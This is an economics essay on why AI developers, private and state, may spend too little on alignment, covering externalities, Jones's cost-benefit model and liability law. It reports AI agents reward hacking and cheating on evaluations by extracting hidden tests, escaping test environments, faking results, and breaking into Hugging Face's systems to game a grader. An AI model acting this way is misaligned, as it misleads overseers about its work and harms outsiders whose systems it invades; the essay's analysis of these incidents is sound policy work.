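# Why too little may be spent on AI alignment: unpaid costs in markets and weak incentives in state agencies

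## Alignment research and the institutions that build advanced AI

AI alignment is the task of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its developers and the public intend, even when the system is capable enough to act against them. Alignment research aims to find, measure or prevent misaligned behaviour. "Safety research" is a wider term that also covers work on misuse, such as stopping a customer from using a model to plan a cyberattack. Misuse differs from misalignment in that a person intends the harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction, listing malicious use as one category of risk and placing loss of control over an AI system in another, malfunctions.

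Economists give two standard reasons to expect companies to spend too little on alignment. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, and safety research also helps rivals who paid nothing towards it. Both reasons concern private firms, but governments already fund and buy AI and may come to build it, so it matters whether officials running such a project would have better incentives than companies do.

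### Scores and intended tasks

Developers train modern AI models partly by trial and reward. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the higher score. The developer wants the task done, but the check detects only what its programmers thought to look for. Sometimes a model satisfies the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

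In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks to estimate their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR classes this as cheating, by which it means raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies instead of solving the problem. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same software set-up.

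The cheating made the measurement close to useless. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its own tasks. Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). METR endorsed none of these numbers. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

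The security company Gray Swan ran leading models through 25 test scenarios and found reward hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. This wide spread suggests that developers have some control over the behaviour, though it is harder to judge how much from one firm's scenarios. A low rate could also mean that a model recognised the test, since Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

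### Harm to people outside the company

When an AI cheats on a test, it mostly misleads its developer, but the same kind of fault can also affect outsiders. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long series of actions on a computer by themselves) attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 while looking for ways to trick the system that graded their cybersecurity tests.

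The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. But Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, worried about a later group of agents that was equally misaligned and much more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

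The reasoning does not depend on the dates. A system that optimises for a score may use other people's computers and accounts to raise it, unless training has ruled this out. The damage it can do then depends on which defences it can get past, how long it can go unnoticed and how many copies can work together. More capable models do better on all three, and alignment is not guaranteed to improve at the same rate. The owners of the computers have no contract with the developer and may never have heard of it, and they cannot escape the risk by choosing another supplier.

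Some observers distrust the forecasts because of who makes them. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when their heads raised the alarm. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told its reporters that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in war. This is a fair reason to discount a chief executive's predictions, but the evidence for the incidents does not rest on his word alone. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's staff published a review across Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in May 2026 that documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and faked results. Anthropic,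 Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

The public record probably understates the number of such events. US companies had no general duty to report them when the Hugging Face attack came to light. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI set the terms of the outside inquiry and limited it to one week of a two-month episode.

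None of this proves that developers spend too little. Because alignment is an unsolved technical problem, a developer that spent the right amount would still have failures. METR, for example, holds that ordinary tests before release cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade the systems that monitor it. To judge how much spending would be enough, one has to know what the money and time would be used for.

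### Care, shared research and waiting

"Investing in alignment" covers three separate decisions, and a developer can make one of them well and another badly.

A developer can take care over its own system by inspecting the data and practice environments in which the model learns, monitoring what the model does inside the company, and following up incidents. METR credited OpenAI with this kind of care even while reporting the cheating. OpenAI did not train GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Such training could push a model to conceal its intentions. The company also monitored internal use extensively and told METR what it found. METR was mildly reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it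 more.

*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports Anthropic's announcement that in 2026 it moved dozens of technical employees, and then more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In the same announcement, the company said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Fixing those flaws is safety work, but much of it has little to do with alignment, so a company's announced safety effort does not show how much it spends on alignment. A developer has some selfish reason to take care, since customers do not want a model that fakes its results, but the benefit of that care is largely limited to the one model and the people it can affect.

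Cleaning up one model's training data improves only that model, but a reliable way of looking inside a model to see what it is pursuing would help anyone who trains one, including competitors and governments. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's founders counted on other companies being able to adopt technical safety methods once one company had published them. The company that does the sharing may bear most of the costs, however. The Decoder reported that METR's staff want companies to let independent researchers work out which "motives" lay behind a serious incident and how training produced them. The whole industry could learn from the findings, but the company that opened its models and training data to outsiders would bear the embarrassment and the risk to its secrets. A developer can therefore be careful with its own releases without publishing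 any safety research, or the reverse.

Developers also decide how long to wait before training or releasing a system. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur reported that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called it substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often a few months apart and Chinese models generally trail by six to twelve months. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Waiting costs little in salaries, but the developer loses sales and perhaps its lead, and how much it loses depends on whether competitors also wait.

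A delay also helps only if researchers can use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about misaligned agents. He calls current models an almost endless source of insight and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

Others doubt that the mixture is right. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts without argument that skilled execution with a moderate amount of caution will make the risk acceptable. Zvi thinks a company that races to the front to set a good example also draws others into the race, which is not worth it if the example falls far short of what safety needs. Amodei grants part of this, since he writes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.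 A company with a large alignment team and a few well-placed delays may be doing roughly enough if Amodei is right, but if Zvi is right, it is underinvesting badly, however much it pays its researchers, because it will not wait long enough.

### Who builds frontier AI

At the end of 2026, most builders of advanced AI are companies. The leaders include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose newest models in November, as listed in Zvi's *AI #195*, were Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google. Their competitors include Meta and xAI in the United States and Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, according to KTVU, so it must now answer to stock-market investors as well as pursue its founders' aims. Governments have also become more involved. India pays for computing power for domestic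 developers, and Gulf states invest their sovereign wealth (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). Google signed a deal with the Pentagon, and the White House asked Anthropic to stop widening access to its Mythos model, though it had no specific legal power to require this, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake.

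A private developer is a company that trains frontier AI systems and answers to owners or investors. A state developer is a government agency, military programme, state-owned firm or public laboratory that trains such systems or directs their training. Kalash argues that nationalisation has already begun, because it usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on public contracts, and only rarely with a seizure. This is a reasonable description of the trend, but whether a developer counts as a state developer depends on who directs the training. A government with a small non-voting stake, the form Kalash recommends, leaves decisions about training to the company.

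### Market failure and government failure

A market failure occurs when people trade freely, each acting sensibly for their own ends, and reach a result that is worse for them as a group than another they could have reached. One cause is an externality, a cost or benefit that prices don't reflect and that falls on people outside the decision, such as the owners of hijacked computers. Another is a public good, something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid. A published alignment method comes close to being a public good. Underinvestment in safety means spending less on it than would be worthwhile if the costs and benefits to everyone affected were counted.

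Market pressure does not always work against safety. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Zvi suspects that some recruits name whatever reason they expect Anthropic to like. Amodei also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

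Government failure, the counterpart of market failure, occurs when a public body produces a worse result than it feasibly could because of the incentives of the people who run it. The kind that matters most for alignment is bureaucratic incentive failure, in which officials choose too little safety because their own pay, promotion or standing does not depend on it. Suppose that two more months of testing might reveal a dangerous fault in a new model. A company manager who orders the tests gives up two months of sales. The head of a state laboratory has no sales to lose, but may have promised a minister a launch date and may expect to have moved to another post before any fault does its damage. Neither of them bears the harm that a fault would do to strangers.

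A government also does not automatically want what its public wants. According to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, four in five Americans would keep AI safety rules even if these slowed development, while President Trump opposes binding regulation. Wiblin campaigns for stronger rules, and his figures concern a government that regulates AI, not one that builds it. He also believes that AI was among the larger reasons for the governing party's heavy losses in the 2026 congressional elections. The state has an advantage over companies here, because voters can punish a government in a way that outsiders cannot punish a company's managers, at least where there are elections and the harm is gradual enough for people to react.

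A fair comparison between companies and states considers how each actually behaves and why. If developers spend too little on alignment, the cause may be the market itself, because prices leave out harm to third parties and companies that delay lose ground to competitors. Another possible cause, which would also affect a state developer, is that the people who decide how much risk to take are not the people who would be harmed. Public ownership is a plausible remedy for the first problem, but it would help with the second only if it gave decision-makers more reason to protect the people at risk, which depends on what the officials in charge stand to gain and lose.

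## What counts as spending too little on alignment

Judging whether developers underinvest in alignment requires an estimate of how much spending would be worthwhile for everyone affected. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much income a society should give up to lower the chance that AI kills everyone in it. He uses the method that governments use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

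### From a small risk to a sum of money

US agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million when they write safety rules. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, not what they would pay to escape certain death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

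Jones applies this price to a 1% risk of death from AI. One percent of $10 million is $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Paying that much can make sense because it protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger comes once within the next 10 or 20 years, spreading the payment over that time gives roughly 5 to 10% of income a year. This first calculation assumes that the money would remove the whole risk.

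Jones draws a rough comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back their economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount, but the comparison shows that he counts as spending anything a society gives up to be safer, including output it never produces. The AI risk he considers includes both a malicious person using AI to design a deadly virus and a superintelligent AI itself killing people. His benchmark is therefore for safety as a whole, and he doesn't say how much of it should go to alignment.

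### How the model works

The full model allows for the possibility that safety spending is ineffective. A typical person divides their income over a period of years between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. Everyone faces that risk once, at the end of the period, and those who survive enjoy the rest of their lives. In the main version, the person is selfish and gives no weight to future generations.

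The best division is the one at which the last dollar does equal good either way:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

The left side is the extra well-being from one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the amount by which one more dollar of safety spending lowers the risk, V is the value of the life a survivor would go on to have, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the same condition becomes

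s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average US consumption, which is $56,000 a year. With a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1% risk, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the person should spend a little under 2% of income on safety.

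A fuller answer needs a curve that links spending to risk. Jones uses δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx), where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, N is the number of people who each spend x, and α measures how quickly risk falls as total spending rises. He sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half, and assumes society has ten years. He chooses α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. One year's GDP would then cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second would cut it to 0.625%, and no amount could cut it below 0.5%.

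On these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. That is almost nine times the 1.8% of GDP in the cautious calculation, because spending is more effective in the fuller model. At the best point in that model, 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.275%, compared with 0.01% in the cautious calculation. Both effectiveness figures are guesses. The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

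| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP, per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| 5 years until the danger instead of 10 | 16.9% |
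| 20 years until the danger | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

The 12.5% is lower than the baseline because better methods do the same work with less money. A developer with good alignment techniques may therefore be right to spend less than one with poor techniques, so a large budget is not by itself a sign of a good decision.

### How often the right amount is zero

Because the model's inputs are uncertain, Jones solved it 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share of it from 0 to 100%, and the part of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99%. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the time society had to act from 5 to 20 years. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Jones's August 2025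 slides repeat all three figures, and Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, also reports an average slightly above 8% and zero in about a third of runs. The conclusion that at least 1% is justified in most scenarios remains in the abstract of Jones's chapter in a University of Chicago Press volume.

Fewer than 2 runs in 100 gave an answer above zero but below 1% of GDP, so in this model the best amount of safety spending is almost always either zero or large. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero fell to 12.8%. Counting one future generation while keeping the lower range of risk gave an average of 18.4%, with zero in 15.0% of runs.

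Spending nothing is right when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates the return on that dollar as ξ × T × WTP, where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate and T is the number of years. WTP, or willingness to pay, is the expected value of the lives that the removable risk would take, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, a 40-year-old who survives the next decade has about 30 years left, worth some 120 years of consumption. The removable risk is half of a 1% risk of losing those remaining years, so WTP is 0.5% of 120, or 0.6. With ξ at 0.5 and T at 10, the first dollar returns about three dollars' worth of safety.

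If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the return would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the risk were 0.1%, since the return would then be 0.3. A society could therefore be right to spend nothing on AI safety, but it would have to believe that the danger is very small or that researchers can do almost nothing about it.

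### Other routes to the same conclusion

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who decides on behalf of all humanity. "P(doom)" is the informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They ask how much of this risk the planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to be rid of it. They split the probability into four parts:

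p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI comes to do every economically valuable task better than people, and p₂ is the chance that such an AI then takes over the main decisions in society. p₃ is the chance that its goals are misaligned from the start, and p₄ is the chance that an AI that starts with good goals cannot correct them when circumstances change. If each is one half, the combined chance is about 19%. Alignment research aims to lower p₃ and p₄, whereas slower development or rules that keep people in charge would lower p₁ or p₂.

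Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with a realistic dislike of risk would spend a great deal to prevent extinction, even if it were unlikely. If no amount of effort could remove the risk, the planner might prefer never to build AI. Jones leaves out that choice because he assumes that AI will arrive anyway. The planner's preference reverses only if greater wealth can keep adding to human well-being without limit, in which case the riches AI might bring could outweigh the danger. Even then, the planner would spend heavily to reduce the danger.

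*Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. It rejects longtermism, the view that decisions made now should give heavy weight to the interests of the very many people who may live in the far future, as a basis for policy in a democracy, because that view would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for small cuts in the risk of extinction. On this argument, a state has reason to spend even if it cares only about its own citizens, so a state developer that neglected safety would be failing by its own government's cost-benefit standards.

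### What developers and governments spend now

Evidence about actual spending is much thinner. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts the world total for 2024 at just over $100 million ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). This is a pseudonymous forum post, written with the help of AI, and it gives no source for the number. It also puts the top of Jones's range, 8% of GDP, at $1.5 trillion a year for the United States, although the post's own figure for 1% of GDP implies about $2.3 trillion.

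The post doesn't say whether its $100 million includes work inside AI companies. If it does, the figure is probably out of date. Anthropic moved well over 100 employees to safety work in 2026. If each cost half a million dollars a year, including computing time, that transfer alone would cost more than $60 million a year, though part of that would pay for ordinary computer security.

Still, even a large error in the estimate would not close the gap with the benchmark. If the true figure were a hundred times higher, the world would be spending $10 billion a year. For the United States alone, Jones calls spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify, and Gilson reports that 1% of GDP would be more than $310 billion. A reader who accepts the model's baseline can be confident that the world underinvests without knowing exactly how much it spends.

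Better figures from companies would not be easy to interpret. Growiec and Prettner use "alignment" to mean that a very capable AI's goals fit with long-run human flourishing. They distinguish this from companies' practice of training today's chatbots on people's ratings to make unwanted answers rarer, and they say experts agree that such training will not work for much more capable systems. A company could still count the full cost of this training as alignment spending, even though the training also makes the chatbot more pleasant to use and so easier to sell. To divide the cost between the two purposes, an auditor would need internal records of who did which work and on which computers.

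Pledges of computing power have similar weaknesses. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Because the pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power, it became a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI acquired more. Outsiders could not see how much the team received. Growiec and Prettner note that OpenAI has since dismantled the team.

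Governments, at least, publish budgets. In *Existential AI risk* (September 2025), a comment on Jones's work, the economist Judith Chevalier reported that Congress and the President had kept up spending on asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

### Disagreement about the size of the risk

The 1% in the baseline is low by the standards of AI researchers. In a survey of thousands of them, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, doubts that such answers are reliable, because people tend to misjudge small probabilities and the wording of a question affects their answers. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AI research association AAAI, who complained that many of the survey's questions took the perspective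 of people already worried about existential risk.

Individual estimates differ much more. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of p(doom) that run from below 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to more than 95%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI would kill everyone. They also list 0.38% for "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. In Jones's baseline, the first dollar stops paying for itself when the risk falls to about a third of 1%. The superforecasters' estimate therefore only just justifies spending, and it probably would not if most of the risk they foresee comes later in the century, after the ten years that the model covers. LeCun's estimate implies spending nothing. Much of the disagreement over whether the world underinvests in alignment is about the size of p(doom).

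Lashkari also asks what to do when nobody can put a trustworthy probability on an event. One cautious rule is to plan for the worst probabilities that the evidence allows. This rule does not necessarily call for more spending, because the worst case here combines a high risk with safety research that achieves little, and the weakness of the research is a reason not to spend.

### Whether the price of a life carries over to extinction

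The $10 million figure comes from small risks to separate people, and extinction would be a different kind of event. To see what Americans actually pay to avoid such an event, Chevalier looked at asteroid defence. She roughly estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on it, including a 2022 mission that pushed a harmless asteroid off its path. She guesses that this effort halved a risk of about 2.4 in a million per year that an asteroid would destroy all or a substantial part of the United States. Over ten years, the risk falls by 1.2 in 100,000, which prevents about 4,000 expected deaths among 340 million people. The country therefore paid about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for someone who has survived the next decade.

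If a life is valued at $0.75 million, the return on the first dollar in the baseline drops from 3 to 0.3, and the best budget is zero unless the risk exceeds about 3%. The researchers' median of 5% is above that threshold, but Jones's own 1% is not.

Whether the low price is a good guide depends on why Americans pay so little. Chevalier suggests that people may think extinction less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, or they may want protection but find it hard to judge tiny probabilities and press for the right amount. A 2023 survey she cites better supports the second explanation, since 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% opposed it. If the public wants more protection than it gets, spending on asteroid defence is too low and cannot show what a life is worth. She adds that AI is a harder case, because the public cannot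 easily tell whether officials spend enough when the probability of disaster is in dispute.

Some of what the model omits would raise the figure. Lashkari lists catastrophes that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of political power, and Jones's selfish baseline leaves them all out. But Lashkari also estimates that the United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on climate change. Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety would be about as much, whereas 8% would be far more than the country spends on any comparable long-term danger.

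### Whether extra money would help

Spending might also reduce the risk from AI less than Jones supposes, or not at all. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* wrote that many people who try to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of having increased it. The commenter worried that if a government suddenly spent $100 billion a year, the result could be worse than if it spent nothing, depending on who made the decisions. Jones's model leaves out that possibility by assuming that more money either lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. If some spending did harm, for example by paying for research that mainly made models more capable, the right amount to spend would be zero in more than a third of the runs.

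A second comment on the same post pointed out that charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's calculation. The benchmark still holds, because spending on safety can be worth more than it costs without being the best use of the money. The comparison does weaken the case for safety spending by a donor who could give to either cause, but it applies less to a government that values its own citizens' lives at $10 million.

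A shortage of people would have a similar effect to ineffective research. In the model only total spending matters, so a sudden rush of money works as well as a steady flow. In a field with few trained researchers, a rush would at first mostly raise salaries and draw in people who had to learn the subject. Anthropic's transfer of staff suggests that companies can partly avoid this by moving skilled engineers from other work, since they don't need training from scratch. But engineers cannot make up for missing ideas. If, as Amodei believes, the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about misaligned agents, the same budget would have achieved less then than it would now.

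If people and ideas are scarce, waiting may be a more useful form of spending than research. The sales that a developer loses by waiting count as spending, just as the output lost in the pandemic does, and Jones suggests slowing down as one strategy. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how fast AI develops, and he doubts that decisions about safety and speed can be separated cleanly. Research budgets are therefore a poor measure of what a developer gives up for safety. A company with a small alignment team that forgoes several months of sales may be spending more, in Jones's sense, than one with a large team that never waits.

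## Catastrophic risk as a cost the developer does not pay

Jones's estimate adds up what everyone in a society would pay to be safer. A company that trains a frontier model has reason to spend less than that, because its owners collect the profits but would suffer only part of the harm if the model went badly wrong. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou described the same problem in his 1920 book *The Economics of Welfare*. Sparks from railway engines burned the woods beside the line, and as long as the railway did not have to pay for the damage, it had no reason to count it as a cost of running trains. Economists now call such a cost a negative externality.

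### The owners' sum and society's

Suppose a developer spends x dollars on safety, which leaves a chance p(x) of catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost the developer's owners L, and it would cost everyone together, owners included, H. The owners do best by spending until one more dollar saves them exactly one dollar of expected loss:

−p′(x) · L = 1

The best amount for society follows the same rule with everyone's losses in it:

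−p′(x) · H = 1

Here −p′(x) is how much one more dollar of spending reduces the chance of catastrophe. This reduction shrinks as spending grows, because developers can make the cheapest improvements first. Since H is larger than L, the owners spend too little.

Suppose a developer is worth $850 billion and its model could cause $5 trillion of damage. Shareholders can lose at most the $850 billion their shares are worth. A safety measure that cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth $8.5 billion to them (1% of $850 billion) and $50 billion to society (1% of $5 trillion). If the measure costs $6 billion, the company has reason to pay for it. If it costs $20 billion, the company turns it down, even though society would gain $30 billion on net.

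The effect on total spending depends on how quickly money reduces the risk. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 10% and every $10 billion halves the remaining risk, the owners would spend about $26 billion and leave a 1.7% chance, while society would want about $51 billion spent, leaving a 0.3% chance. The company would spend about half as much as society wants and leave nearly six times as much risk. If the chance started at 1%, the owners would spend nothing, while society would still want about $18 billion spent.

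The $8.5 billion is an upper limit, because owners who expect the company to survive a disaster, or expect someone else to be blamed, will count less. But some shareholders, such as a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies, would lose on all their holdings in a $5 trillion disaster, so they should want more caution than the developer's own share price would justify.

Outsiders also gain from AI in ways that a developer can't charge for, such as a cheaper medicine that a model helped to discover. A developer that waits two months delays these benefits as well as the danger. The externality argument supports a longer wait only if outsiders gain more from the avoided harm than they lose from the delay. The argument applies more easily to monitoring and careful training, which take little away from outsiders.

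### Who paid for the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems to cheat on a test. Hugging Face had not agreed to this and stood to gain nothing from the test result.

Hugging Face found the intruders itself and shut them out. Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*, which relies partly on Reuters, reports that the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI made contact only on or around 20 July. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew of it. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that commercial AI tools refused to process the attackers' code because they couldn't distinguish an investigation from an attack. The company instead ran an open model on its own machines to go through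 more than 17,000 actions.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the full record of the agents' actions and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to new cyber defences, but he did not sue. By late July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request, though eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that the company said it was helping Hugging Face and taking part in the forensic investigation.

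Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) estimated that the affair also cost OpenAI millions of dollars, including computing time to analyse the incident, but cautioned that the company might have drawn on its existing research budget. An OpenAI security engineer told a conference that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

OpenAI admitted in an August technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in, and that the agents had also reached other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The missed warnings fit the externality explanation, since following them up would have taken OpenAI staff time and mainly protected other people, but ordinary mistakes would explain them just as well.

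Courts may yet make OpenAI bear more of the cost. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, describes a lawsuit claiming that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct, which OpenAI says has no merit. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued, alleging that careless testing had made the company a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety and called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

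California wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits from its risky practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a tiny sum for a leading AI company, but it could count violations in other ways and reach a far larger total. The profits might be worth more, but a judge would first have to work out which came from careless testing.

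This case is easier for the law to handle than a catastrophe would be. Hugging Face is a single, identifiable victim with the skill to investigate, the damage was small relative to OpenAI's wealth, and everyone agrees whose agents caused it.

### Bargaining with eight billion people

Private bargaining can remove some externalities without a court. In his 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost", the economist Ronald Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops. If the two can negotiate at no cost, they will agree on the number of cattle that is best for them jointly, and the law on who is responsible for the damage will affect only who pays whom. Coase knew that negotiating is seldom free and expected bargains to fail where it costs too much.

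Delangue's meeting with OpenAI's executives was a bargain of this kind, although it came after the damage. No similar meeting could settle the risk of a catastrophe. In the invented example, the safety measure is worth $41.5 billion to people other than the owners. That is about $5 for each of eight billion people, which is too little for anyone to spend time negotiating over. Anyone who paid the developer to be careful would also protect everyone else for free, so each person has reason to leave it to somebody else. Some of those at risk are children or not yet born, and cannot bargain for themselves.

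It is also unclear what the parties would be trading. The law establishes who owns a field, but it does not clearly establish whether a developer may impose a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster on strangers or must buy their consent. A government can bargain on behalf of its citizens, but in practice it does so by regulating or taxing.

### Damages and the judgment-proof developer

Courts usually correct an externality after the harm occurs, by making whoever caused it pay. If a developer expected to pay for all the damage it caused, L would equal H and self-interest would lead it to take the right amount of care. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in a 1986 article, "The Judgment Proof Problem", why this fails when the harm exceeds what the injurer owns. A company that cannot pay the full damages is "judgment-proof", and it takes only as much care as is worthwhile to protect its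 own assets.

The hypothetical developer is in this position. The $8.5 billion its owners would pay for the safety measure is already based on a perfect court taking everything the company has.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks reasonable. Because a careful company owes nothing, a negligence rule can lead even a company with limited assets to take enough care. But it would not do so in the example with a 10% starting risk. Suppose the court required the $51 billion of spending that is best for society. The developer could spend that and owe nothing, or it could spend $26 billion and face an expected loss of about $14 billion. The second option totals only $40 billion, so the developer would choose to be negligent. Only a company with more than about $1.8 trillion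 to lose, a little over a third of the harm, would meet the standard.

A negligence rule also requires courts to determine what counts as reasonable care. For frontier AI, specialists disagree about this, and companies have written most of the existing standards themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and note that most risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. According to Fortune, the law has not settled how to treat a break-in by AI agents that would be a felony if a person did it.

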